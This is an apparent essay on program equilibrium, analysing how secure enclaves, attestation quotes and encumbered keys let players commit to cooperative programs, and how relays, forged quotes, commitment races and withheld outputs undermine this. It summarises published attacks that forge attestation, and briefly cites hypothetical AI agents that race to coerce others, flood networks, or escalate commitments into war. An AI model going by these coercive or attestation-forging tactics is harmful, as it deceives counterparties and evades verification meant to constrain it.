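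The proposal relies on a construction service that both players trust and on transfers that the machine can verify. It also requires more than a single Prisoner's Dilemma needs. For one game, the machine needs exclusive control only over whatever the game's actions use, and the player can keep control of everything else.

### Keys that only the enclave holds

Cryptographic keys make such a transfer possible without a construction service. A private key produces digital signatures, and anyone can check them with the matching public key. On nearly every blockchain, a transaction is valid only if it carries a signature that matches the account's key (Austgen, Vilardell and Juels, 2026, *Crossroads*). If only the program holds the private key, the program controls the account and the owner does not.

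Suppose each player owns a digital token worth 1 to itself and 3 to the other player, and cooperating means transferring the token. Measured from the starting position, player 1's payoff is 3c₂ − c₁, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma above. The players could then proceed like this:

1. Player 1 launches its program in an enclave. The program generates a new pair of keys there, and its measured code contains no instruction that would export the private key.
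2. The program puts the public key and player 2's challenge into its output. The quote covers both, so player 2 learns that the private key belongs to an enclave running the agreed program.
3. Player 1 transfers its token to the account that this key controls. It can no longer move the token itself.
4. Player 2 does the same with its own program and token.
5. Each program checks the other's quote and confirms that the other token is in the account that belongs to the key in that quote. If everything matches, it signs a transfer of its token to the other player. Otherwise it returns the token to its owner.

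The enclave has to generate the key itself. If player 1 generated it elsewhere and loaded it into the enclave, player 1 could keep a copy and move the token before the program did. The quote also has to contain the public key. Otherwise, player 1 could show CliqueBot's quote but put the token in an account that player 1 controls by hand.

When both conditions hold, the program's decision determines what happens to the token, because the blockchain accepts only the program's signature. Player 1 can't substitute a different action. But even though only the program controls the key, Player 1 can still withhold the signed transfer or give the program false information about the other account.

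Austgen and his co-authors call this kind of arrangement key encumbrance. A policy governs the key, and people who meet the policy's conditions can obtain signatures but never learn the key. In the token example, the policy is CliqueBot's rule.

Much of the research on key encumbrance treats it as a threat. Cryptocurrency systems rely on the assumption that individuals control their private keys, and *Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) presents a wallet platform built to demonstrate how fragile that assumption is. *DAO Decentralization* (2023), which studies bribery in blockchain organisations governed by votes, comes with an open-source wallet of this type. A voter whose key is bound by a policy can sell a vote and be unable to back out. Although the organisation would want to prevent such a sale, it is the kind of credible commitment that program equilibrium requires.

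Kelkar, Babel and colleagues (2023) developed proofs that counter encumbrance in *Complete Knowledge*. According to *DAO Decentralization*, such a proof shows that someone has revealed, or could have revealed, the entire private key to an eavesdropper. An encumbered wallet can't produce this proof without giving up its own guarantee, so an application can exclude encumbered keys by requiring the proof from every account.

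In the token game, player 2 wants the opposite assurance, that nobody outside the enclave has ever known the key. If player 1 can prove complete knowledge of the key, player 2 should refuse to play.

### Actions that no key controls

Exclusive control of a key ensures that the attested program is the one that acts if an action takes effect only with a valid signature from that key and nobody can replace the key. Blockchain transfers meet these conditions, even on chains such as Bitcoin that have no smart contracts. Commands to an online service may meet them too, if the operator accepts only that key and won't issue a new one. A bank account usually doesn't, because the owner can prove who they are and ask for new credentials.

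A program can't perform physical acts such as delivering a machine, though it can sign a promise that the machine will be delivered. The players could put a deposit under the program's control, to be forfeited if the delivery fails. A player gains 1 by defecting, so a deposit of 1 is enough if every failed delivery is reported to the program. If only half are reported, the deposit has to be 2. Either way, somebody has to report reliably on what happened outside the computer.

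Cooperation that consists of *not* doing something is harder still to guarantee. Suppose two companies have exchanged confidential data and cooperating means not selling it. An enclave can hold one copy under strict rules, but a company that kept another copy can sell that one. The blockchain avoids this problem for tokens because it records only one current owner for each, but there is no such register for information.

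Assets outside the enclave also matter when a player can use them to undo the result. Player 1's program may transfer the token as agreed, but player 1 may then refuse to pay player 2 an unrelated debt of the same value. The table then no longer shows the players' actual payoffs. For a particular asset in a particular game, exclusive control therefore ensures that the attested program is the one that acts, but Stiennon's objection concerned everything an agent might do.

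### Relayed quotes

Player 2 may receive a valid quote from an enclave other than the one it thinks it is dealing with. Suppose player 1 runs a defecting program. When player 2's challenge arrives, player 1 forwards it to a genuine CliqueBot enclave, perhaps on a rented server, and returns that enclave's quote. The signature is valid, the measurement is right, and the quote includes the random number player 2 just sent. That number shows that the quote is recent, but not whose enclave produced it.

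Engineers usually encounter this problem when a client sends confidential data to a cloud service. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, analyse attacks in which an impostor reads the client's request and passes it on to the real service, so the client still gets the expected answer. They describe two ways to do this, and both require the credentials to pass as the service. The attacker also needs either access to a live enclave that the client's rules accept, or a copy of the long-lived private key that the quote certifies, which can be used on ordinary equipment. In some designs this key is also the service's credential, so the attacker needs to steal only the key.

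A common defence is to include a hash of the connection's public key in the quote. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a verifier that recomputes this hash from the key the connection actually uses, so a quote forwarded from elsewhere doesn't match. Gu and colleagues go further and tie the evidence to a temporary key that the enclave creates for the current connection. *PRA-TLS* (2026) instead checks whether two enclaves are on the same machine by testing whether they can derive the same machine-specific key.

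It is unclear how well these defences work in practice. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of binding a quote to an encrypted connection, and none prevented relays. The affected systems included Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. This seems to conflict with the more confident account in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*. One possible explanation, suggested by Gu and colleagues' analysis, is that a binding may hold while the service's credentials are secret but fail once an attacker has them.

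The token game depends much less on the connection, because player 2 only needs to know which program controls player 1's token and isn't sending a secret. Suppose player 1 relays a quote from a CliqueBot enclave on somebody else's server. If the token is in the account belonging to the key in that quote, the genuine CliqueBot controls it, and the relay does no harm. If the token is anywhere else, player 2's program finds an empty account and defects. This is an inference from the design above, and it applies only when the action is a signature that the blockchain checks. If cooperating means sending a confidential file, a relay is as dangerous as it is for a cloud customer.

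### Relaunching before the key controls the token

Player 1 can launch CliqueBot in an enclave, collect the quote, then shut the enclave down and launch a program that defects. It can also launch twenty enclaves with different programs, collect a genuine quote from each and decide later which one to use. Until player 1 transfers its token in step 3, the enclave's key controls nothing of value, so player 1 loses nothing by discarding it.

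If player 2's program cooperated after checking only the quote, player 1 could therefore discard CliqueBot, keep its token and collect 3. After the transfer, this no longer works, because a newly launched program generates a new key that doesn't control the token. If player 1 abandoned the old enclave, it would lose the token too.

Player 1 is therefore committed once the blockchain confirms the transfer. The earlier launch and quote don't commit it to anything, so the other program should ignore a quote if the account is empty. Restarting the enclave after the transfer, or running copies of it, raises different problems because all the instances may have the same key.

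### Forged quotes

Everything so far assumes that only a genuine enclave can produce a quote and that nobody can read the private key inside the enclave. In 2025 and 2026, researchers broke one or both of these assumptions on most types of server hardware that offer attestation.

The relevant products are Intel's SGX, which protects individual programs, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines. Three attacks became public in October 2025, all requiring physical access to the server.

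The Hacker News (2025) reported that the Battering RAM attack compromises SGX and SEV-SNP on machines with DDR4, an older generation of memory. KU Leuven put the cost of the attack hardware at less than 50 euros. WireTap, which also works on DDR4 machines, extracts the secret key that SGX uses for attestation. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* puts the cost at less than $1,000 in second-hand electronics, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* puts the time at 45 minutes.

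In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended such attacks to the newer DDR5 memory, again for less than $1,000. Earlier work had estimated that comparable equipment would cost about $170,000. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's system classed as fully up to date. With such a key, they could sign quotes for any program on any computer, without an enclave. They also passed Nvidia's attestation for graphics processors while running the work unprotected.

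Two attacks followed in 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that the Fabricked attack forges SEV-SNP attestation reports with a 100 per cent success rate and without physical access. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device, built from $159 worth of parts, that affects all three technologies on DDR5 machines.

| Attack | Products | Reported cost of equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
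| Battering RAM, 2025 | SGX and SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap, 2025 | SGX, DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Theft of an attestation key |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Theft of Intel attestation keys, and of signing keys inside AMD virtual machines |
| Fabricked, 2026 | SEV-SNP | No physical access needed | Access to protected memory and forged attestation reports |
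| DDRop, 2026 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, DDR5 | $159 | On TDX, an attacker's own program passes attestation as a trusted one |

DDRop comes closest to the situation in a program game. On a TDX machine, the attacker launches a virtual machine with any software it likes and obtains a valid attestation report with the measurement of a different, legitimate program. Player 1 could run a program that defects and show player 2 the measurement of CliqueBot. De Meulemeester and colleagues have published the designs for the device and say that installing it takes only a brief visit.

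A player that can read the enclave's memory doesn't have to forge a quote. It can run the genuine CliqueBot, show a genuine quote, transfer the token, then extract the private key and move the token by hand. Chuang and colleagues similarly took a private key directly from the enclave of a node on Secret, a blockchain network that uses SGX to keep its contracts private, and used it to obtain the network's master key. Such a theft brings back Stiennon's problem, because player 1 can again act without its program.

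The manufacturers don't consider this a failure of their products. Intel said in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this kind remain out of scope. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations, for the same reason. Both companies also placed DDRop outside their threat models, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

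This position makes some sense for a cloud company with guarded buildings and a reputation to protect. But a player who owns the machine can open it up and take as long as it likes, so physical access is normal here. Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in blockchain projects that let anybody join with a home machine that passes attestation.

New hardware is unlikely to fix the problem soon. Intel said that no microcode update (a patch to the processor's internal instructions) could change the memory encryption that the attack exploits. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix.

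### What forgery has to cost

If forgery is possible, cooperation depends on whether it pays. (The calculations from here on are arithmetic on the payoffs, not published results.) Suppose player 1 pays c for an attempt to pass off a defecting program as CliqueBot, and the attempt succeeds with probability p. If it succeeds, player 2's program cooperates and player 1 receives 3. If it fails, both programs defect and player 1 receives 0. The expected payoff is 3p − c, against 2 for honest cooperation, so cooperation holds when

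3p − c ≤ 2.

If forging does not itself lower a player's payoff, it must fail at least one time in three. This is the same threshold for x as before, with x equal to 1 − p here. If forgery always succeeds, forging must itself lower the player's payoff by at least 1, the amount a player gains by defecting against a cooperator.

The condition assumes that player 1 finds out whether the forgery worked only when player 2 reacts. But anyone can check a quote with the manufacturer's public key, so player 1 can test the forgery before sending it and run the honest program if it fails. The expected payoff of an attempt is then 3p + 2(1 − p) − c, or 2 + p − c, so cooperation holds only when c is at least p. Suppose a forgery works half the time and attempting it takes 0.2 off the payoff. Testing raises the expected payoff of the attempt from 1.3 to 2.3, which is more than the 2 that player 1 gets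 by running the honest program from the start.

The equipment for the physical attacks is also reusable. Suppose that for a one-time cost K, Player 1 is certain to succeed at forgery in n interactions. Player 1 then receives 3n − K instead of 2n, so cooperation holds when K is at least n. If one unit of payoff is worth $10, the $159 in parts for DDRop equals 15.9 units, and forgery becomes profitable at the sixteenth interaction. With $1,000 of equipment, it becomes profitable after 100 interactions. The $159 excludes research and assembly, so the first forger pays more, but anyone who uses the published designs avoids most of the research.

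People already entrust much larger sums to enclaves. BuilderNet, an Ethereum service that runs on TDX, processes millions of dollars a month. Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator could profit at the expense of BuilderNet's users without being detected.

Some players will lack the skill or the nerve to forge. If a share q of the players forge successfully, an honest player receives 2 from the others and −1 from the forgers, or 2 − 3q on average. That is more than the 0 it would get by always defecting, as long as fewer than two thirds of players forge. Honest players may therefore go on cooperating in a population with many forgers. They still have a reason to start forging, because however many others forge, it gains them 1 against an honest player (3 instead of 2) and 1 against a forger (0 instead of −1).

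### What revocation changes

A manufacturer can revoke a machine's certificate, after which other players reject its quotes, so a forger can use the same machine only for a limited time. Suppose revocation comes after m forged interactions and a replacement processor costs R. The forger has gained m and spent K on equipment and R on the processor, so a single cycle is profitable only if m is greater than K + R. But the equipment can be reused after revocation, so a player who repeats the cycle many times pays K once and R each time. In the long run, cooperation holds only if m is at most R.

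If a new processor costs 200 units, revocation has to arrive within 200 interactions. This is hard to guarantee because a forger can start a thousand interactions in one afternoon, before the first victim has time to complain.

Revocation deters more strongly if the player can't come back with a new processor. A player with N interactions ahead of it earns 2N by cooperating. If it forges m times and the others then exclude it for good, it receives 3m − K. When the equipment is cheap, the player gains by forging only if it completes more than two thirds of its interactions before the others exclude it. A company about to leave the market has few interactions left to lose, so exclusion hardly deters it.

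Someone also has to prove the forgery. The other side's defection doesn't prove it, because a genuine CliqueBot also defects if its host shows it the wrong quote. Even a convincing complaint takes time. Sakurai notes that someone has to report the machine to the manufacturer, which may be slow to act.

A manufacturer cannot simply revoke every vulnerable machine. Chuang and colleagues concluded that their results applied to nearly all server products of this kind on the market, so revoking them all would leave almost no machines to attest with.

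### Keeping the machine away from its player

If physical access makes forgery cheap, the players can agree to accept only machines that neither of them can touch. Sakurai proposes that an organisation with guarded premises certify the unique identifier of each of its processors. A verifier compares this identifier with the one in the manufacturer's evidence, which adds about 5 milliseconds to ordinary attestation. An attestation key stolen from another machine fails this test because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the processor it came from. The organisation can also revoke a machine without waiting for the manufacturer. Intel offers a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD one for registered cloud companies.

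The players now have to trust the organisation to keep them and their accomplices away from the hardware. This is less trust than Tennenholtz's shared computer would require, because the organisation doesn't have to run the programs honestly. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who get into the building, while De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion as ways to gain the access their attack requires. If a technician accepts a bribe of B for forgery in n interactions, cooperation holds when B is at least n. This is the same condition as before, but a bribe would probably cost far more than $159.

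*Crossroads* reduces the reliance on hardware further. It splits each private key among the members of a committee, and at least t of them must sign each transaction. Members sign only what a public smart contract authorises. If each member would accept a bribe of b, a cheat has to spend t × b, and cooperation holds when this is at least n. Austgen and colleagues use enclaves only as an optional extra defence, and they cite the recent attacks that forge attestations among the hardware's known weaknesses.

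## What changes when one side commits first

In the token game, player 1 puts its token under its enclave's control before player 2 does, whereas Tennenholtz's players choose their programs simultaneously. Whether this order breaks the theory depends on what player 2 still had to decide when it learned about player 1's program.

### The order of messages and the order of choice

On a network one message always comes first, but this does no harm if neither player can still change their program. Suppose both players fixed their programs yesterday, and today player 1's quote arrives a second before player 2's goes out. Player 2's program, B, reads player 1's program, A, and outputs run(B‖A), which depends on the two programs and not on which quote came first.

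The assumption that both players choose their programs simultaneously fails if player 2 can read player 1's program before choosing its own. Player 1 is then the leader and player 2 the follower. Player 2's attestation quote can't rule this out, because the challenge in it proves only that the program ran after the challenge was issued, not when player 2 chose the program.

To commit first, player 1 has to show its program and be unable to replace it. An attestation quote shows the program, but player 1 can still relaunch a different one until its token is locked.

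### Cooperation survives

Suppose player 1 locks its token under CliqueBot and publishes the code. Player 2's best reply is still CliqueBot, so player 2 submits it and both players cooperate.

A visible first move removes the equilibrium in which both programs always defect. The leader can avoid it by submitting CliqueBot, because a follower who sees CliqueBot does better by submitting the same program than by defecting. A leader facing a rational follower can therefore secure a payoff of at least 2.

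This works only because CliqueBot's cooperation is conditional. If player 1 committed to cooperating whatever happened, player 2 would defect and player 1 would receive −1.

### What the leader can take

The leader can get a payoff above 2. (The calculations in this part are arithmetic on the payoffs.) Suppose the leader's program contains the measurement of one particular program, which always cooperates. The leader's program defects against that program with probability d and otherwise cooperates, and it always defects against any other program.

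A follower that submits the unconditional cooperator expects 3(1 − d) − 1, or 2 − 3d. Any other program gives it at most 0, so it submits the cooperator as long as d is below two thirds. The leader then expects 3 − (1 − d), or 2 + d.

| Probability that the leader defects | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
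| 0.66 | 2.66 | 0.02 | 2.68 |

The leader can get a payoff close to 8/3 and leave the follower with almost nothing. The follower can always secure 0 by defecting, and 8/3 is the most the leader can get from any agreement that gives the follower at least 0. Such a deal yields a lower total payoff than full cooperation, since the follower loses 3 for every 1 the leader gains. If the players can also pay each other money, the leader can instead demand full cooperation plus a payment of just under 2, which brings its own payoff close to 4.

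Tennenholtz's folk theorem allows this lopsided outcome, along with mutual cooperation and many others. When the players choose in sequence, only the leader's favourite outcome comes from a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning one that does not depend on threats a player would rather not carry out. The follower could threaten to reject everything except CliqueBot, but once the leader has committed to d = 0.6, rejecting the offer would lower the follower's payoff by 0.2.

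Attestation provides all the information about the follower that the leader's program needs, because the program only compares two measurements. If the token is divisible, the program doesn't need random numbers either. It can transfer 40 per cent of the token instead of cooperating 40 per cent of the time, so the leader loses 0.4 and the follower gains 1.2. The expected payoffs are the same as for d = 0.6.

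The follower takes a risk by submitting an unconditional cooperator, because a leader who can still swap programs will switch to one that always defects, leaving the follower with −1. At d = 0.6, the follower should take that risk only if it thinks the chance of such a swap is below one in six.

To make a real take-it-or-leave-it offer, the leader's program also has to hold the token until the opportunity to trade has passed. If it returns the token as soon as player 2 refuses, the players can start again, and player 2 has lost only some time by refusing.

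### Threats between smart contracts

Most of the formal work on ordered commitments concerns blockchains, where anyone can read a smart contract and its owner can't withdraw it. In *Game theory on the blockchain*, Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021) model a contract as a "cut" that removes some of its owner's later moves from the game. Players deploy their contracts in a fixed order. If only one player has a contract, the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium. If two players have contracts, the first can make its cut depend on the second player's contract, in effect announcing a response to everything the second player might do. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach note that deploying first is never a disadvantage, because a player can always deploy an empty contract.

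*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) gives a small example. Player 2 has a coin and can hand it to player 1, who can then trigger nuclear annihilation. Without contracts, player 2 keeps the coin because player 1 would never carry out a threat to trigger annihilation. If player 1 first deploys a contract that automatically triggers annihilation unless it receives the coin, player 2 hands the coin over.

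The leader can induce an outcome if it can threaten the follower with one the follower likes less. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it can threaten mutual defection, worth 0 to the follower, to obtain mutual cooperation, worth 2. It can't make the follower cooperate while it defects, because the follower would then get −1, less than the threatened 0. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach's model has no randomised strategies, so the leader and follower would each get exactly 2 in it. The leader's larger share in the table requires lotteries or divisible stakes, which are common enough when the stakes are money.

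Computing the best contract can be hard. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give an algorithm for two contracts in a game where every player sees all earlier moves. Its running time grows with the size of the game tree times the number of possible endings. They also prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard when the number of contracts is unlimited, which in practice means it is infeasible for large games. This difficulty offers some protection in complicated negotiations, but none in a game with four outcomes.

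Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if such commitments, in any order, leave its equilibrium payoffs unchanged. The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is not resilient, since commitments raise both players' payoffs from 0 to 2. Program equilibrium depends on this lack of resilience, which market and auction designers regard as a security hole.

Their main example is a pair of escrow contracts for online sales. In one, the buyer pays a deposit and loses it after disputing a delivery that turns out to be correct. Suppose an item is worth 100 to the buyer, the price is 60 and the deposit is 20. The seller first deploys a contract that commits it to sending a wrong item unless the buyer has committed to disputing the right one. The buyer complies, because getting the item and losing the deposit leaves it with 20, while refusing gets its money back and leaves it with 0. Without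 the attack, it would have had 40. The seller earns nothing extra, so the attack requires a seller willing to hurt the buyer for no profit. The other escrow contract asks an outside arbiter to settle disputes. Because the arbiter sometimes errs, a seller who provokes a false dispute may lose money, and Landis and Schwartzbach prove that this version is resilient.

Leaders can also profit at the expense of someone outside their group. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) considers auctions of identical items. Suppose two items are for sale and three bidders each want one, which they value at 6, 8 and 10. Normally the two highest bidders pay slightly more than 6 each. Suppose instead that the bidder with value 10 first commits to bidding two cents if the others bid one cent, and slightly more than 6 otherwise. If the others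 bid one cent, they have equal chances of winning the second item almost free, which is worth about 3 and 4 to them, compared with 0 and 2 under normal bidding. All three bidders are better off, and the auctioneer loses nearly all of its revenue of 12.

*Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) describes how a seller that commits first can take the buyer's entire gain. The sellers are block producers, who decide which transactions enter a blockchain. The buyer prefers an earlier block. If waiting one block reduces the value of the service from 1 to 0.9, the first producer can normally charge 0.1. But suppose it commits to charging nothing whenever a rival sets a price below 1. Rivals then can't win the buyer by charging less than 1, so they may as well charge 1. The first producer then collects the buyer's gain through a side payment.

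Landis and Schwartzbach don't consider this last attack feasible today, partly because most blockchains support only a limited set of instructions. Enclaves would remove that obstacle because they run ordinary machine code. However, a host can stop an enclave much more easily than it can stop a smart contract.

### Racing to be the leader

If committing first is an advantage, both players will want to do it. Suppose each player can either wait, and then choose simultaneously, or race to commit to the demand with d = 0.6. If both race, one usually commits first, and each is equally likely to be that player. But with probability k, each commits before seeing the other's program. Both programs then defect, because neither faces the unconditional cooperator.

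| | Player 2 waits | Player 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 waits | 2, 2 | 0.2, 2.6 |
| Player 1 races | 2.6, 0.2 | 1.4(1 − k), 1.4(1 − k) |

As long as k is below six sevenths, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does. But both do worse if both race than if both wait. The race is therefore a second Prisoner's Dilemma, created by the technology meant to solve the first.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes this worry in general form for agents that choose purely by expected consequences. Such agents don't care, for example, whether someone acted maliciously to create the options they now face. They give in to a credible threat unless they worry enough about getting a reputation that may invite more threats. Kokotajlo thinks this concern for reputation outweighs the pressure to give in in most ordinary situations, where little is at stake.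 But when the stakes are high or reputation counts for little, whoever makes the first threat can have a huge advantage. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do so at once, they crash.

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo uses "first" to refer to what an agent has learned about others when it chooses, not to clock time. This is the same distinction as between choices and messages. The essay also describes two AI systems that end up at war even though neither intends to bully the other. Each commits to punishing unfair demands, but they define fairness differently, and the war follows years later. Kokotajlo says he holds these strong claims weakly. Attestation would make such commitments easier to prove to others, which would strengthen the incentive to race.

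Sun and colleagues expect deployed agents to compete for the leader's position, for instance by flooding a network so that a mediator never receives the other agents' commitments. They cite an experiment in which a learning agent came to propose contracts that gave it nearly all the gains from cooperation. They also describe block producers who read other people's pending transactions and insert their own just before or after them. The host in a program game has some of this power because it carries every message to and from its enclave.

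Replies to Kokotajlo's essay suggest that a follower should sometimes refuse offers that are better than nothing. It can accept an unfair offer with a probability just low enough to make the offer unprofitable for the leader. With d = 0.6, the leader gets 2.6 if the follower accepts and 0 if it refuses. If the follower accepts three times in four, the leader expects 1.95, which is less than the 2 it would get by submitting CliqueBot. The follower gives up only a quarter of the 0.2 it would expect from always accepting.

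But the leader has to know about the policy before it commits. If it finds out afterwards, a refusal only hurts both players. The follower therefore needs a commitment of its own. DiGiovanni adds that even in a program game for the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, another agent's program may use a biased coin to insist on an outcome barely better than mutual defection. He also notes that several outcomes can look fair in asymmetric games, and that agents in a race don't share common knowledge before they choose their programs. The discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* includes a similar doubt about whether advanced AI systems would converge on one idea of fairness.

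Agents that hurry may also commit before they understand the situation. *Open-minded updatelessness* proposes that an agent reconsider its plan when it discovers a possibility it had never thought of. An attested program can do this only if its measured code already allows revisions, and the other player must then trust that the owner won't use them as an excuse to defect.

In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed a simpler defence, in which an agent does not simulate the other until it has committed. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw and now claims only that the method may keep a small clash between commitments from escalating. Not looking at the other agent before committing is still a useful idea for program games, because cryptography can help enforce it.

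### Committing in secret

*Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) defines a commitment scheme as a protocol with two phases. The sender first commits to a value without giving the receiver any information about it, then reveals the value and proves that it is the original one. No published work appears to apply this to attestation measurements, but doing so is simple.

1. Each player finishes its program and calculates the measurement M. It also picks a long random number, called a salt.
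2. Each player hashes M together with the salt and its own name, and publishes the result.
3. When both hashes are public, the players reveal their salts, measurements and code.
4. The players launch their programs. Each program accepts a quote only if its measurement matches the one that the other player committed to in step 2.

The salt is necessary even though M is already a hash. CliqueBot's measurement is public, so without a salt player 2 could hash the measurements of all well-known programs and see which result matches. The name stops player 2 from copying player 1's hash and later copying the salt and code as well. Each player must also be limited to one hash, because otherwise it could publish twenty and choose which to reveal after reading the other program.

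The challenge in a quote shows that a program ran after the challenge was issued, and the salted hash shows that the player chose the program before the hash was recorded. To establish when that was, both players need a record of the hashes that neither host can alter, such as the blockchain that holds the tokens.

If player 2 changes its program after seeing player 1's code, the new measurement doesn't match the hash player 2 committed to, so player 1's program defects. Player 2 then gets at most 0. This protection depends on the check in step 4, which has to be part of the measured code.

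With these precautions, the players again choose without knowing each other's programs. All the outcomes in Tennenholtz's folk theorem, including mutual defection, can again occur in equilibrium. The players still have to coordinate on matching programs. They can agree on a public program in advance, but pairs of programs built with MAGE don't fit this scheme, because neither player can calculate its own program's measurement until the other has shared information about its code.

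The scheme prevents a player from peeking, but a player who wants to lead can still reveal its program by publishing its code and salt with its hash. If player 2 reads them before publishing its own hash, it becomes a follower again. Player 2's best defence is to publish its hash before it reads anything. Player 1 then knows that player 2 can no longer adapt, so a public demand would be pointless. Both players may still hurry to publish, but under this scheme being early only protects a player from the other's demands.

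A player who dislikes the other player's program can also refuse to reveal its own.

### Revealing private information under conditions

So far the players have known everything about the game except each other's programs. In many negotiations they also have private information, which a program can disclose conditionally. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies players who submit devices that choose both an action and which other players learn their owner's private information. Both choices can depend on the other players' devices.

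In their example, two countries dispute some territory, and country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong. If it thinks a weak army is likely enough, the two countries go to war even when the army is strong. Inspectors could establish the army's strength, but they would also discover which of two locations is country 2's weak point. Country 1 would gain by attacking the right location and lose more by attacking the wrong one, so it attacks neither while both seem equally likely to be the weak point. Country 2 therefore refuses the inspection, and they go to war although both would have preferred a settlement.

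A conditional device solves this. Country 2's device discloses everything, but only to a device that will accept the agreed settlement and leave the weak point alone. If country 1 submits any other device, country 1 learns nothing and faces the punishment.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for such games. The devices can sustain any achievable outcome in which every player, whatever its private information, expects at least as much as it would get under punishment. This includes every efficient outcome, meaning one where no player can do better without another doing worse. An earlier theorem by Forges (2013), without disclosure, excludes outcomes that would tempt a player to lie about its information. DiGiovanni and Clifton don't need that restriction because their devices can verify the information. As in CliqueBot, each device checks whether the others are the expected ones,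 so matching measurements would be enough for this check.

The two researchers acknowledge that a player has to prove that the code it shares governs its behaviour, and that showing the code may reveal its private data. They suggest separating the strategy from the private data, or letting copies of the agents inspect each other inside a secure box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out forbidden information.

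An enclave is fairly close to that box. The measured code can contain only the rules for disclosure, while the secret enters after launch through an encrypted connection. Each side can read the rules without seeing the other's data. The enclave can also release less than the model's devices do. Country 2's inspection report could go to a program that calculates a settlement and outputs only the terms, so nobody in country 1 sees the location of the weak point. The terms may still reveal roughly how strong the army is, but country 2 wanted country 1 to know that.

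In the model, a device can't disclose a false fact, but an enclave accepts whatever its host enters, and attestation doesn't check whether it is true. The inspectors would therefore have to sign their report, and the program would have to check the signature. A security failure also does more lasting damage than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If country 1 forges an attestation quote or reads the enclave's memory, it learns the location, and country 2 can't take the information back by defecting.

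The order of choice matters here too. DiGiovanni and Clifton assume that the players submit their devices simultaneously, but a player who commits first could demand full disclosure and offer terms barely better than punishment. Committing first can also hurt a player with a secret. A country with a strong army, for example, may prefer a tougher program, and choosing it would reveal the country's strength before the other side has committed to anything. Exchanging salted hashes of the programs first hides this information until both programs are fixed.

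## Hosts that withhold a program's output

After both players have fixed their programs and exchanged quotes, each host can still abort by stopping its program or withholding the output. The program game leaves out this move. In the model of Pass and colleagues, only the host can resume an enclave, so attestation can rule out a wrong action but can't guarantee that the program acts at all. A mathematical proof about the program's behaviour has the same limit.

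### What a missing output does to the payoffs

What a host gains by aborting depends on the settlement rule, which turns the signed outputs, or their absence, into payoffs. Suppose that both players in the token game run CliqueBot, the quotes match, and both programs sign a transfer. Player 2 releases its transfer and player 1 withholds its own. (The calculations here are arithmetic on the payoffs unless they come with a source.)

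| What the missing output does | Player 1 receives | Player 2 receives |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as defection | 3 | −1 |
| Leaves player 1's token locked for ever | 2 | −1 |
| Counts as cooperation | 2 | 2 |
| Cancels the game | 0 | 0 |

Had player 1 released its transfer, both would have received 2.

A missing output counts as defection if the token goes back to its owner after a deadline. Player 1 then earns 3 instead of 2 by withholding. CliqueBot can't punish this, because it has already compared the programs and found them identical, so x is 0. Player 2 has the same incentive, so both hosts withhold, and the players are back in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma even though each has an attested copy of a cooperative program. It doesn't help if player 2's program waits until player 1's transfer is on the blockchain, because then player 2 can withhold.

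Without a deadline, the token stays in the enclave's account. Player 1 loses the token whether or not it releases the transfer, so cooperation is an equilibrium only because player 1 gains nothing by withholding. A transaction fee of 0.01 is enough to make withholding the better choice. Player 1 can also demand a ransom. The token is worth 3 to player 2, and if player 2 pays 1.5 for its release, player 1 ends up with 3.5.

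A smart contract could instead transfer each token by default unless the owner's program signs a refund. A host then gains nothing by withholding "cooperate" and loses 1 by withholding "defect". But the other player now has a reason to block messages. Player 2 can submit a program that always defects, wait for player 1's CliqueBot to sign a refund, and flood the network until the deadline passes. If this works with probability p, player 2 expects 3p, which is more than the 2 from honest cooperation when p is above two thirds.

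Cancellation avoids these problems. The contract moves both tokens if both signed transfers arrive before the deadline, and otherwise returns both. A host that withholds or blocks a transfer gets 0 instead of 2, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium again, and neither player has to put up extra money.

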